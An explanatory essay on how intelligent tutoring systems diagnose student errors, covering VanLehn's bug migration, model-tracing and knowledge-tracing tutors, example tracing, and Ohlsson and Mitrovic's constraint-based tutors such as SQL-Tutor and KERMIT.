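VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reproduces a test on which one child used three different repairs. The child seems to have learned borrowing from two-column examples, and so to have understood that one borrows from a column that is both next to the current one and leftmost. In 365 − 109, no column fits that description when the borrowing starts in the units. The child can get past this impasse in three ways:

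- Borrow from the leftmost column, which gives 166.
- Borrow from the next column, which gives the correct answer, 256.
- Add ten to the units without taking anything from another column, which gives 266.

On three of the test problems, the child added ten and took nothing away. The child borrowed correctly on two later problems and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven more. There were also slips on four of the problems. The child was missing the same piece of knowledge throughout, but no single bug fits the test, so a program that allows only one will report that the errors are random.

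VanLehn calls this switching bug migration. Brown and VanLehn predicted it before anyone had evidence of it, but they write that the first data suggesting it shocked them, because they had assumed that a student's bug would be as permanent as a bug in a computer program. Under their theory, a student should switch only between bugs that are repairs to the same impasse, which makes migration different from random error. DEBUGGY gave no diagnosis for students who switched bugs during a test, so Brown and VanLehn had to look through tests by hand, and they found only a few examples.

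Other students kept their bugs. When VanLehn retested students two days later, they often had the same bug, and some still had it after six months. In one study, the share of students with stable subtraction bugs fell sharply with age. The last column of this table is what remains after subtracting VanLehn's two figures from 100%:

| Grade | Stable bugs | Bug-free | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 49% | 19% | 32% |
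| Fourth | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Fifth | 13% | 60% | 27% |

VanLehn attributes the decline to more of the older children knowing the correct procedure, but this can only be part of the explanation. Even without the bug-free students, the share with stable bugs falls from 60% in third grade to 44% in fourth and about a third in fifth. A bug library therefore suits beginners best, because by fifth grade most students who still need a diagnosis don't have a stable bug for the program to find.

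Repair theory has trouble explaining why any bug is stable, because a repair gets the student past an impasse without changing the underlying procedure. VanLehn suggests that students sometimes generalise from their own repairs as they would from a teacher's examples. A child who has borrowed from the leftmost column several times may come to treat this as the rule. A child who gets help at the impasse instead has a correct example to generalise from. VanLehn calls this proposal mostly speculation, and at the time of writing he had not yet built it into a working model.

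A diagnostic program can also allow for migration. Langley and colleagues' program, ACM, diagnoses errors without a bug library. It searches for a sequence of basic operations, such as adding ten to a digit or moving to the next column, that leads to the student's answer. It then infers rules for when the student uses each operation. If the rules inferred so far can't produce the next answer, ACM treats the student as having switched procedures and starts a new model.

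Langley and colleagues gave ACM ten correct answers followed by ten that fitted the smaller-from-larger bug, and it found where the change occurred. They had made up these answers, though, and had not yet tried the program on real students' subtraction. A child who switches twice and also slips four times would be a much harder case, because a slip can look like the start of a new procedure, and they don't claim to have solved this. ACM is also incomplete in its own way, because the conditions its designers set to speed up the search prevent it from modelling some errors, such as reducing a digit in the bottom row.

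### Slips, bugs and misconceptions

The right response to a wrong answer depends on the kind of error. After a slip, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3, a child may only need to check the work, whereas a bug calls for a change to the procedure. Langley and colleagues describe the smaller-from-larger bug as a missing condition. A child with this bug has a rule for finding the difference between the two digits in a column, but the rule doesn't require the larger digit to be on top. One could correct the procedure by adding that condition, without knowing what the child believes.

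A misconception is a false belief about the subject. *Misconceptions and Learning Algebra* describes students who are used to seeing 2 + ½ written as 2½ and conclude that 2 + x is the same as 2x. They think a plus sign means that two terms should be joined. The same belief might lead a student to turn 2 + 3x into 5x, the error that VanLehn attributed to adding before multiplying. If so, a lesson on the order of operations would not help that student much.

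One misconception can lie behind several bugs. Borrowing correctly rearranges a number without changing its value, as when 62 becomes 50 + 12. A student who answers 28 to 62 − 44 has added ten to the units but left the 6 alone, which amounts to subtracting 44 from 72. A student who answers 219 to 306 − 187 has changed the 0 to 9 while borrowing but taken nothing from the 3, which amounts to subtracting 187 from 406. A bug library lists these as separate bugs, but both students may have failed to understand that borrowing must not change the number's value.

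For this reason, Langley and colleagues think teachers should correct misconceptions instead of bugs wherever possible. They propose that a program look for the route to the student's answer that breaks the fewest principles of the subject, and report those broken principles. The program would not need to reconstruct the student's whole procedure.

This assumes that faulty beliefs cause faulty procedures, which is not certain. Langley and colleagues acknowledge that Resnick and Omanson found experimental evidence against it, but don't consider that evidence strong enough to give up the idea. VanLehn regards written arithmetic as virtually meaningless to most of the students who learn it. If he is right, a child with Always-Borrow-Left may have no false belief about numbers, only a wrong generalisation about where to write things on the page. Explaining what borrowing means might then help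 less than showing the child a three-column example.

Researchers also don't all distinguish errors from misconceptions in the same way. Brown and VanLehn wrote that bugs seem to reflect mistaken beliefs about the skill, and *Common errors in mathematics* describes a continuing debate over the distinction. Wrong answers alone are often not enough to tell whether a student has a mistaken belief or a habit, since both can produce the same digits.

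### What tutors actually diagnose

Many tutoring systems don't look for known bugs. Van der Bent, Jeuring and Heeren, in *The Diagnosing Behaviour of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reviewed 40 tutors that either had been in classroom use or had been through tests on real students' data. They identified eight aspects of a student's work that these systems diagnose. Most of the examples below come from their review and concern the equation 5x + 6 = 7x:

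| Aspect | What the tutor looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the step is acceptable | 2x + 6 = 0 is wrong |
| Difference | How far the step is from an expected one | 2x + 6 = 0 is one sign away from −2x + 6 = 0 |
| Redundancy | Whether the step is superfluous | Rewriting 5x − 7x + 6 = 0 as −7x + 5x + 6 = 0 |
| Type of error | A broad class of fault | 5x − (7x + 6 = 0 has a missing bracket, which is a syntax error |
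| Common error | A known buggy rule | 5x + 6 + 7x = 0, where the student moved 7x without changing its sign |
| Order | Whether the steps come in the right sequence | Collecting the x terms before dividing |
| Preference | Whether a correct solution is the one the teacher wants | Solving the equation by algebra instead of by trial and error |
| Time | How long the student took | A long pause may mean that the problem was hard |

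All 40 tutors diagnose correctness, but only one uses the time students take. Time is hard to interpret because students often work at home, where a long pause may mean only that they have gone to get something to eat.

The subjects differ most in how tutors describe an error once they have found one:

| Subject | Tutors | Diagnose common errors | Diagnose type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 91% | 46% |
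| Programming | 15 | 33% | 87% |
| Physics | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| Other | 12 | 33% | 67% |

Two of the tutors appear under more than one subject. The groups are small, and van der Bent and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance. The percentages reflect what designers chose to build, which may not be what helps students most. Still, the contrast between mathematics and programming is large, and the review's explanation, that programming problems have far more possible solutions, is plausible.

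School mathematics problems usually have one correct answer and only a few sensible ways to reach it. To solve 5x + 6 = 7x, a student will probably start by moving a term to the other side, and can get that wrong in only a limited number of ways. A designer can collect the common mistakes and write a buggy rule for each. But the number of rules can become impractically large even in subjects as simple as fractions.

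A program that adds up a list of numbers can use a loop or recursion, count forwards or backwards, and keep the total in a variable with any name. A longer program with ten independent choices of three options each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, correct versions. A student who leaves out the last number in the list might have stopped a forward loop too soon, started a backward loop too late or ended the recursion one call early. A library of bugs would have to cover the same bug in every form. Each form would also be rarer than the bug as a whole, so the designer would need to collect many more students' programs to find it.

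Broad types of error are easier to check because they don't depend on how the student chose to solve the problem. A compiler can find a missing bracket in any program, and test inputs can reveal a wrong total whatever kind of loop produced it. Programs can also fail at more levels than equations can, so knowing that the fault lies in the syntax or the variable types already narrows the search. But a student who learns only that the total is wrong still doesn't know why it leaves out the last number. Free-text reasoning can vary at least as much as programs can, which is a reason to expect taxonomies of language-model errors to be coarse too.

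Several tutors, including the LISP Tutor for programming and PAT2Math for algebra, check whether a step is correct before they search for a buggy rule. If a tutor finds no match in its library of buggy rules, it can still mark the step wrong, but it can't explain the mistake. Tutors that check in this order miss a buggy rule when it happens to give a correct result. Van der Bent and colleagues mention a tutor by Arends that looks for such cases and can report that a student's expression is equivalent to the right one but came from a buggy rule.

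## How does a model-tracing tutor follow a student's steps?

A model-tracing tutor compares each step a student takes with the steps that a rule-based model of the skill could take next. It does this while the student is solving the problem, whereas BUGGY and PIXIE worked mainly from answers that students had already written. John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building model-tracing tutors in 1983, for geometry proofs and the programming language LISP. The group at first built them mainly to test ACT, Anderson's theory of how people acquire skills.

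### Production rules

According to ACT, a skill consists largely of production rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, and the condition usually includes a goal. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives an example from algebra: if the goal is to solve an equation for x and the equation has the form ax = b, divide both sides by a. To solve 2 + 3x = 20, a model would first need another rule that subtracts 2 from both sides. That gives 3x = 18, and the division rule can then apply.

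An action can also set a new goal, so the student plans the next step without typing anything for it. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule for getting the second element of a list in LISP. The rule's actions are to write "car", an operator that returns the first element of a list, and to set the goal of giving "car" a list that starts at the second element.

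Different rules can produce the same symbol, so the researchers could check whether students were learning rules or symbols. Students' speed and accuracy improved with practice on the rule, whichever symbol it produced.

Designers choose how much work each rule does. Anderson, Boyle and colleagues (1986), in *Cognitive Modelling and Intelligent Tutoring*, used three rules to expand 3(5x + 2): one for recognising that the 3 multiplies everything in the brackets, one for writing 15x, and one for writing + 6. A single rule could have covered all three steps, but students have trouble with the separate parts, so the tutor needed to teach them separately. No rule models how to work out 3 × 5, because students starting algebra can already multiply. At that level of detail, the LISP tutor needed about 500 rules and the geometry tutor about 300.

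### Matching a step to the rules

The tutor keeps a description of the problem, the student's entries so far and the current goals. When the student enters a new step, the program searches for a sequence of rules that would produce it:

1. Find every rule, correct or buggy, whose condition holds.
2. Apply one of them. If it only sets a goal, go on applying rules until one produces a visible step.
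3. Compare that step with the student's. If they differ, undo the changes and try another sequence.
4. Stop when a sequence matches, or when there are no more to try within a set depth.

Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, works through the sum 1/6 + 3/8. The student has to convert both fractions to a common denominator and enter the new numerators and denominators in boxes, in any order. Four rules can choose a denominator, one of them buggy, and after each of these the model can fill any of the four boxes. The program may therefore have to check 16 sequences to interpret the student's first entry. Suppose that entry is a denominator:

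| Entry | Rules that produce it | Tutor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Find the least common multiple of 6 and 8, then write it | Accepts it |
| 624 | Choose any common multiple, then write it | Accepts it |
| 14 | Add the denominators (a buggy rule), then write the sum | Marks it wrong and explains that the student needs a common multiple |
| 9 | None | Marks it wrong |

The tutor rejects 9 because the model can't produce it. It would reject a correct step for the same reason if the designers had overlooked the rule behind it, so they have to anticipate every reasonable way of solving the problem.

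They can't list every common multiple of 6 and 8, since there are infinitely many, so the rule behind 624 checks that both denominators divide the number the student entered. This is close to how a constraint works, because the rule tests a property of the answer instead of generating the answer independently.

When a student asks for help, the tutor uses the same model to find a correct next step and shows the hint attached to that step's rule.

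### A session with the LISP tutor

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the original LISP tutor with a hypothetical student who must write the function create-list. Given the number 8, the function should return the list (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8). The instructions tell the student to count down and add each new number to the front of the list. The tutor checks the code almost symbol by symbol and doesn't comment while the student stays on a correct path.

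The student begins by typing "loop". The program will need variables to store the counter and the growing list, so the tutor replies that a different operator has to come first. The student then types "let", which creates variables. The tutor can't determine which of the two variables the student means to create, so it displays a menu. The student chooses the counter.

Next, the student sets the counter to 1. That would be right in a function that counts up, but this exercise is meant to give practice in counting down. The tutor points out that the starting value must change each time someone uses the function, and asks how the function receives that value. The student corrects the line but soon mistypes "loop" as "lop". The tutor asks whether the student meant "loop".

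Near the end, the student has to put a new number at the front of the list and uses the operator "list". The tutor explains that this combines 7 and (8) into (7 (8)), a list inside a list, when the student wants (7 8). The student then tries "cons", which is correct and completes the function.

This student makes mistakes on about 30% of steps, twice the usual rate. If a student makes the same type of error three times, or two errors that the tutor doesn't recognise, the tutor supplies the next step and explains it.

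### When several rules produce the same step

In the fractions example, 24 fits both the rule for the least common multiple of 6 and 8 and the rule that allows any common multiple. The tutor accepts the entry either way, but it uses the matching rule to record which skill the student has shown. If its search stops at the first match, it credits whichever rule it tried first.

Errors can be ambiguous too. A student who writes "list" instead of "cons" may not understand the difference or may have had a lapse. Anderson and colleagues wanted the student model to report both possibilities, so that the tutor could judge which was more likely and respond to it.

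Planning that the tutor cannot see makes the problem worse. If a student makes five decisions between one visible step and the next, and each has three options, there are 3⁵, or 243, sequences to consider. The computers of the time were slow at matching rules, and students would not wait minutes for a reply.

The early tutors kept the search small by making students show more of their thinking. For each inference in a proof, the geometry tutor had students select the statements they were using, name the rule and then enter the conclusion. The LISP tutor's editor supplied a template for each operator and balanced the brackets, so students had less to type. If a step was still ambiguous, students chose what they meant from a menu. They complained that the menus slowed them down.

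The early tutors also required students to correct each error before going on, so the code in the LISP tutor never contained more than one bug at a time. DEBUGGY had to search through combinations of bugs because it received only finished tests, and PROUST, another programming tutor of the 1980s, had the same difficulty with finished programs.

A tutor that keeps students on known paths may reject good solutions. Later versions of the LISP tutor let students finish a program that the model didn't recognise, then ran it on test cases. Anderson and colleagues report that only about 5% of these unrecognised solutions worked. The rules therefore covered the correct programs well, at least for short exercises whose instructions often specified the method. Coverage would probably be worse on longer or more open problems.

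The buggy rules were less complete. Anderson and colleagues could account for about 80% of students' errors at best, and found the rest too rare or too far from the correct answer to analyse. The tutors could still reject these errors and offer hints. By 2000 the group's tutors mostly no longer diagnosed misconceptions. Corbett and colleagues preferred to let students work out for themselves what had gone wrong and ask for help if they needed it.

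### Estimating what the student knows

Model tracing interprets one step at a time. To choose suitable problems, a tutor also needs to estimate which rules the student has learned. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) describes the group's method for this. The method treats each rule as either learned or not learned. Each time the student has a chance to use a rule, it updates the probability that the student has learned it.

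Let p be the current probability. The method also needs a slip rate s, the chance of an error on a rule the student knows, and a guess rate g, the chance of a correct step without knowing the rule. Bayes' theorem gives a revised probability q:

After a correct step: q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After an error: q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The student may also learn the rule from the attempt, with probability t. The new estimate is therefore q + (1 − q)t. The basic method assumes that students never forget a rule and that they are as likely to learn from an error as from a correct step.

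Suppose that p = 0.4, s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1. After a correct step, q = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the chance of learning raises the estimate to 0.775. After an error, q = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the estimate becomes about 0.17. The same rates give quite different results for students who start elsewhere:

| Estimate before the step | After a correct step | After an error |
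|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.775 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

A student with a strong record probably still knows the rule after getting a step wrong. Even the student whose estimate fell from 0.40 to 0.17 would rise to 0.53 with one correct step. A single error is therefore weak evidence that a skill is missing, and the tutor needs several attempts to draw a firm conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the tutor has attributed the error to the right rule, which is uncertain when a step requires several rules.

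In the top row, the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.11 after an error because the assumed 10% chance of learning outweighs the evidence from the mistake. Other rates can produce worse results. If s + g is greater than 1, for example, a correct step counts as evidence against knowing the rule. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* analyses the equations and identifies a range of values for which the method behaves as intended.

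The tutors set these rates for each rule using data from earlier students, then adjust them for each student. A student normally moves on when the estimate for every rule in a section reaches 0.95. With the rates above, a student whose estimate for a rule starts at 0.40 would need three correct steps in a row to reach that level.

Corbett and colleagues report a test of these estimates with 25 students who worked through five sections of a LISP course until they reached that threshold. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, and the students scored 88%, 81% and 81%. It was worse at ranking individual students. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the first test and 0.66 on the third.

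Further studies examined why the model overestimated scores and found little sign that students had forgotten the material or stopped trying. Corbett and colleagues concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, the screen listed the skills a student had not yet mastered, so the student could guess that the next step needed one of the operators on that list. The model tended to overestimate more for students who knew fewer facts about LISP, with a correlation of −0.63. A record of correct steps can therefore hide a student's reliance on cues from the tutor.

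Continuing to the threshold did seem to help. Of the students who did so, 56% scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of a group that completed only the required problems. But the students who continued also had more practice, averaging 29 problems beyond the required 38. Schools had less time for extra practice, and their mathematics tutors moved students on after a maximum number of problems. At one Pittsburgh high school, an average of only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before moving on.

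### How much the tutors helped

In the LISP tutor's first trial, a short university course in 1984, students who used the tutor finished their exercises 30% faster and scored 43% higher on a test than students who worked without it. In a later laboratory study, students with the tutor took about a third of the time and scored 30% higher. The students without it failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues think these unsolved exercises explain the whole difference in scores, and that the students might have caught up if they had kept working until they solved everything. If so, the tutor's main benefit was to save time.

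The geometry tutor also raised scores, but the results depended on how schools used it. In a 1986–87 comparison of classes with the same teacher, students who had a computer to themselves scored 14 points higher on an 80-point test of proof skills, after adjusting for their algebra grades. Those who shared a computer scored 4 points higher, which was not statistically significant. In a study of a later version, students who had both the tutor and a teacher who had worked closely on the project averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight. Students with only one of these, or neither, averaged just over three.

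Classes that used the first algebra tutor in 1987–88 did no better than classes without it. Anderson and colleagues mainly blame the interface, which broke a calculation into linked boxes, whereas the test required students to write equations line by line on paper. They add that some students were learning the material well enough anyway, and that others were often absent. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The tutor was based on the same theory as the successful ones, so an accurate model of a skill is evidently not enough to make a tutor effective.

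In 1993–94, students in a new algebra course with a software tutor scored twice as high as other students on tests of solving realistic problems and working with graphs, tables and formulas, and 10% higher on standardised tests. The course also had a different syllabus and teaching style, so Corbett and colleagues don't credit the software alone.

Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, in *Example-tracing Tutors*, cite an independent trial of the algebra course with 17,000 students in 150 schools. This trial also evaluated a whole course, and they report that students taking it learned nearly twice as much in a year as students in ordinary classes. That is a ratio of gains, so the difference in test scores could still be modest if students in ordinary classes gained little.

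### Building cost and example tracing

Aleven cites estimates that an hour of instruction with an intelligent tutoring system takes 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled work to produce. School students spend about 25 to 45 hours a year with one of the group's mathematics tutors, so a year's material would take 5,000 to 13,500 hours to produce. Much of that work goes into the rules, and one model that covered only part of a geometry course had about 665.

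Example tracing lets an author build a tutor without writing rules or programming. The author builds an interface for a problem and then solves the problem in it, once for each method that students might reasonably use. The software records these solutions as a graph, in which each link is a step and each path is a way of solving the problem. The author can add common errors and hints, allow steps in any order, or replace a particular number with a range or formula. During a lesson, the tutor compares the student's steps with the paths in the graph.

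An example-tracing tutor can also wait for an ambiguous step to become clear. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) describes a chemistry problem in which a student enters "1 mol" before naming the substance. The student could be about to convert a mass of methanol into moles, or to use the ratio of oxygen to methanol. The tutor keeps both interpretations until the student names the substance, then drops one. The group's rule-based tutors must choose an interpretation immediately, sometimes by interrupting the student with a menu.

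Projects that produced more than an hour of instruction took 48 to 107 hours of development per hour of instruction. Smaller projects took at least as many hours per hour of instruction as the older estimates. Aleven and colleagues warn that the comparison is rough, since people often estimated their hours afterwards and the older tutors may have gone through more rounds of improvement. They also estimate that total costs fell by a factor of four to eight, but this assumes that programmers cost up to twice as much as the people who replace them.

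A graph covers only one problem. Authors can turn it into a template and fill in new numbers from a spreadsheet, but the new problems must have the same structure. A set of rules can solve any problem its conditions apply to, including ones the designers never worked through. Example tracing also becomes impractical when a problem has too many solution paths for an author to demonstrate. For tasks such as writing LISP programs, Aleven and colleagues still prefer rules, if someone with the skill to write them is available.

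## How does a constraint-based tutor find errors without a catalogue of them?

A constraint-based tutor checks a student's work against conditions that every correct solution must meet. When the work fails to meet a condition, the tutor explains the principle behind that condition. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed this method in 1992 so that designers could build tutors without first collecting students' errors. Antonija Mitrovic's group at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand built most of the early systems that use it.

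### Ohlsson's argument

In *Constraint-Based Modeling* (2015), Ohlsson recalls how answers such as 324 − 65 = 341 frustrated teachers and researchers in the 1980s. A bug library can explain this answer as the smaller-from-larger bug. A tutor can reject it without knowing the bug, because taking 65 from 324 must leave less than 324. This principle doesn't rule out every answer the bug produces. It allows 52 − 17 = 45, for example, because 45 is less than 52. To reject that answer, a tutor needs a further principle, such as that adding 17 back must give 52.

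Ohlsson and Mitrovic, in *Constraint-Based Knowledge Representation for Individualized Instruction*, argue that there are too many kinds of wrong knowledge to list, and that a tutor seldom has enough evidence to tell them apart. If a tutor models a student with 100 rules of ten parts each, the model contains 1,000 small claims about what is in the student's head. The tutor can't test that many claims with a few lines of algebra. Ohlsson and Mitrovic add, as VanLehn does, that a tutor needn't distinguish between students who would get the same message.

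Correct solutions are easier to describe than errors because they all obey the general principles of the subject. *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling* (Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin, 2003) gives this as the starting point of the method. The principles are the same for every student, whereas Payne and Squibb found that pupils at different schools followed partly different mal-rules.

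### A constraint on adding fractions

A constraint has two conditions. The relevance condition, Cr, determines when the constraint applies, and the satisfaction condition, Cs, must then be true. Ohlsson's everyday example is that anyone driving in New Zealand must keep to the left. Someone driving on the right in Chicago doesn't violate this constraint, because it doesn't apply there. Work counts as an error only if it meets Cr and fails Cs.

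Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal (2005), in *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms*, reproduce a constraint that Ohlsson and the programmer Ernest Rees published in 1991:

- Cr: the student gives (x + y)/d as the answer to x/d₁ + y/d₂.
- Cs: d = d₁ = d₂.

In other words, a student may add the numerators only if the denominators are equal, and the answer must keep that denominator. Suppose a program uses this constraint alone and compares the numerators as numbers, so that a 2 matches 1 + 1:

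| Student's work | Correct? | Cr | Cs | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5 | Yes | Holds | Holds | Right |
| 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | Yes | Fails, as 5 is not 1 + 1 | Not tested | Right |
| 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 | No | Holds | Fails | Wrong |
| 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/7 | No | Fails, as 3 is not 1 + 1 | Not tested | Right |
| 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | Yes | Holds | Fails | Wrong |

The student who answered 2/5 probably added the numerators and then the denominators. Another student might multiply the denominators and answer 2/6, and a third might keep the larger denominator and answer 2/3. A bug library would need three entries for these errors. All three answers violate the same constraint, and the tutor can tell each student that numerators can be added only when the denominators match.

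The program misses 3/7 because the constraint applies only when the student's numerator is the sum of the original ones. A designer could add a constraint that covers any answer n/d and requires n × d₁ × d₂ = d × (x × d₂ + y × d₁). For 3/7, the left side is 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 and the right side is 7 × (3 + 2) = 35, so the program would reject it. This constraint catches every wrong sum, but it checks only the final answer, so the tutor can explain little about the mistake.

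The tutor needs more of the student's work to give more useful feedback. Suppose a student rewrites 1/2 + 1/3 as 3/6 + 1/6 and answers 4/6. A constraint on converting fractions could require that x′ × d₁ = x × d′ whenever a student rewrites x/d₁ as x′/d′. The conversion of 1/2 satisfies this constraint, since 3 × 2 = 1 × 6, but the conversion of 1/3 violates it, since 1 × 3 ≠ 1 × 6. The tutor can then point to 1/3 as the fraction the student converted wrongly.

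The last row of the table is a false alarm. The student correctly got 4/6 and simplified it to 2/3, and the new numerator happens to equal 1 + 1. The designer can fix this by loosening Cs to accept any answer that equals the true sum. The program would then accept 2/3 and still reject 2/5. But 2/5 would now violate both this constraint and the general one on wrong sums, so the designer would also have to choose which message to show the student.

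### How a violated constraint might help a student learn

Ohlsson's theory of learning starts from the fact that people catch their own mistakes, as when a speaker says "left" and then corrects it to "right". To explain why people make mistakes they know enough to notice, Ohlsson proposes that they use different knowledge to produce an action and to judge it. Children can therefore recognise an error in someone else's arithmetic and still make errors of their own.

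According to the theory, beginners' rules are too general, and learning narrows them. A student may begin with the rule "to add fractions, add the numerators". When the result violates the fraction constraint, the student can add the constraint's satisfaction condition to the rule, which becomes "if the denominators are equal, add the numerators". The tutor points out violations that the student doesn't yet know enough to notice.

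Ohlsson and colleagues tested this on a computer model that could subtract single digits but not longer numbers. Each time it made an error, they typed in a constraint, and it revised its rules. It eventually learned to subtract correctly by one of two standard methods, depending on which constraints they gave it. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that children learn the same way.

### SQL-Tutor

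Mitrovic began work on SQL-Tutor, the first constraint-based tutor, at the end of 1995. Students read a request in English and write a query for it in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. They find this hard because the requests are often ambiguous and no fixed procedure turns them into queries. Many requests also have several correct queries. According to *Implementing CBM* (Mitrovic and Ohlsson, 2015), the tutor had 400 constraints in its first study in 1998 and later had more than 700.

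Some of these constraints concern syntax and apply to the student's query alone. One requires every query to name its tables after the word FROM. Other constraints compare the student's query with a correct one that the teacher has stored. Suppose the task is to find products that cost from 10 to 20, and the stored query contains "price BETWEEN 10 AND 20". A student who wrote "price >= 10 AND price <= 20" would also be correct.

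Ohlsson and Mitrovic describe a constraint for this case. It is relevant if the stored query uses BETWEEN and the student has tested whether the same quantity is at most some number. The student must also test whether the quantity is at least some other number, and both numbers must match the stored ones. A student who forgets the lower limit violates the constraint, and so does one who writes "price > 9 AND price <= 20", although that is also correct if all the prices are whole numbers. The tutor would accept this alternative only if its designers had anticipated it.

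None of the constraints mentions a particular problem, so a teacher can add a problem by writing its text and one correct query. The tutor also records which constraints each student violates. It can then choose problems that involve constraints the student has trouble with or hasn't met yet.

In the 1998 study, students who had used SQL-Tutor scored 0.75 standard deviations higher in a later exam than students who hadn't. A study Mitrovic published in 2003 found a difference of about 0.5. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average user would have outscored about 77% of non-users in the earlier study and 69% in the later one. But students in both studies chose whether to use the tutor, and Kodaganallur and colleagues point out that neither study compared the two groups' earlier performance. Mitrovic and Ohlsson themselves call the 1998 study uncontrolled. Students who volunteer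 for extra practice may well be keener or more able, so the tutor may account for little of the difference.

The 1998 study also measured how often students violated each of 100 randomly chosen constraints the first time it was relevant, the second time, and so on. The violation rate fell along a smooth curve. Plots of performance against the number of problems attempted are usually much more irregular, and Ohlsson and Mitrovic take the contrast as evidence that students learn in units resembling constraints. The evidence is fairly weak because averaging over 100 constraints and many students would hide a lot of irregularity. The curve also doesn't show whether the students would have improved as much by practising without the tutor.

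By 2015, Mitrovic and Ohlsson could cite 16 studies in support of SQL-Tutor's effectiveness. Most of the ones they describe compare versions of the tutor. In one, students learned faster from messages about the principle they had violated than from other kinds of feedback. In another, adding feedback on correct work halved the time students needed. These comparisons help designers improve a tutor but don't show how much it adds to ordinary teaching.

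### What happens to work the tutor doesn't recognise

If a student's step matches none of its rules, a model-tracing tutor treats the step as wrong. A constraint-based tutor treats work as right if it violates no constraint. Mitrovic and colleagues compare this to the legal principle "innocent until proven guilty", and model tracing to its reverse. The difference matters because both kinds of tutor have gaps in their knowledge. Take a model-tracing tutor whose rules cover fractions but not decimals, and a tutor that has only Ohlsson and Rees's fraction constraint:

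| Student's work | Correct? | Model-tracing tutor | Constraint-based tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 | Yes | Rejects it, as no rule produces it | Accepts it, as the constraint isn't relevant |
| 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/7 | No | Rejects it, as no rule produces it | Accepts it, as the constraint isn't relevant |

A missing rule tends to penalise students who find an unusual solution, whereas a missing constraint tends to let errors through. Even a blank page passes unless the designer includes constraints that require the student to write something. Anyone who builds a checker for a language model's reasoning must likewise decide whether it should reject or accept steps it can't interpret.

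Ohlsson and Mitrovic explain that SQL-Tutor supplements the lenient default by checking whether the parts of the student's query are equivalent to those of the stored one. This makes it harder for a wrong query to pass, but a correct query may fail if the constraints don't cover the way the student wrote it.

Kodaganallur and colleagues, who had taught database courses, found both kinds of mistake when they tried SQL-Tutor. It accepted a query that used OR where AND was needed, and another that linked two tables by the wrong field. It also rejected a correct query that they thought a student might well write. When they put double quotation marks around a piece of text instead of single ones, it reported six errors. Some constraints were therefore missing and others were too strict, but they tried only a few problems, so their results are weak evidence of how often the tutor went wrong.

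### Two pairs of tutors

The best way to compare the two methods is to use each to build a tutor for the same subject. Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin did this for part of KERMIT, Canterbury's tutor for database design. Koedinger belonged to the Carnegie Mellon group that developed model tracing, so the team had an expert in each method.

Students using KERMIT read a description and draw a diagram of the database it calls for. In one problem, some students live in halls, each hall has a unique name and each student has a unique number. The diagram needs entities for students and halls, and a relationship between them. The student number and the hall name are key attributes, which identify a particular student or hall. One of KERMIT's constraints requires every ordinary entity to have a key attribute, so a student who leaves the name off the hall entity violates it.

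Koedinger wrote 25 rules for the model-tracing version, KERMIT-MT, in about 20 hours. They cover the simpler kinds of entity, attribute and relationship. Of KERMIT's more than 90 constraints, 23 cover the same material and also handle more complicated attributes. Mitrovic and colleagues conclude that the model-tracing version was arguably harder to build, but they do not report how long the constraints took to write, so the two writing times cannot be compared.

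The tutors also need different information about each problem. For KERMIT, the author stores a correct diagram and marks the phrases in the text that correspond to its parts. KERMIT-MT doesn't need the diagram, but the author has to describe the meaning of every relevant word and any everyday knowledge the text leaves out. This is more work, but it lets KERMIT-MT advise a stuck student on how to think about the next step, whereas KERMIT can only comment on what is wrong or missing in the student's diagram.

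Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, who belonged to neither group, built two tutors for statistical hypothesis testing, a method for deciding whether a sample supports a claim about a population. In their example, a company wants to open a shop only if the average household income in an area is above $78,000. A sample of households averages $78,560, and the student has to work out whether the $560 difference could be due to chance.

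The constraint-based tutor has 43 constraints and the model-tracing tutor has 76 rules. This table gives the work each would have taken on its own, in person-days. The builders reused most of the first tutor's interface in the second, so the model-tracing column adds the shared work to what they spent on the extra features:

| Task | Constraint-based | Model-tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the problems | 5 | 6 |
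| Building the interface | 60 | 65 |
| Building the checking program | 60 | 0 |
| Writing constraints or rules | 18 | 120 |
| Total | 143 | 191 |

These totals aren't a fair comparison. The 120 days for the rules include learning to use JESS, the existing software that ran them, while the 60 days for the constraint checker produced a program that would work for other subjects too. Kodaganallur and colleagues estimate that, without the time spent learning JESS, a constraint took about as long to write as the corresponding rules. The model-tracing tutor still needed extra rules for planning a solution. The researchers accept that constraint-based tutors take less work to build, but argue that the better help from a model-tracing tutor justifies the extra work.

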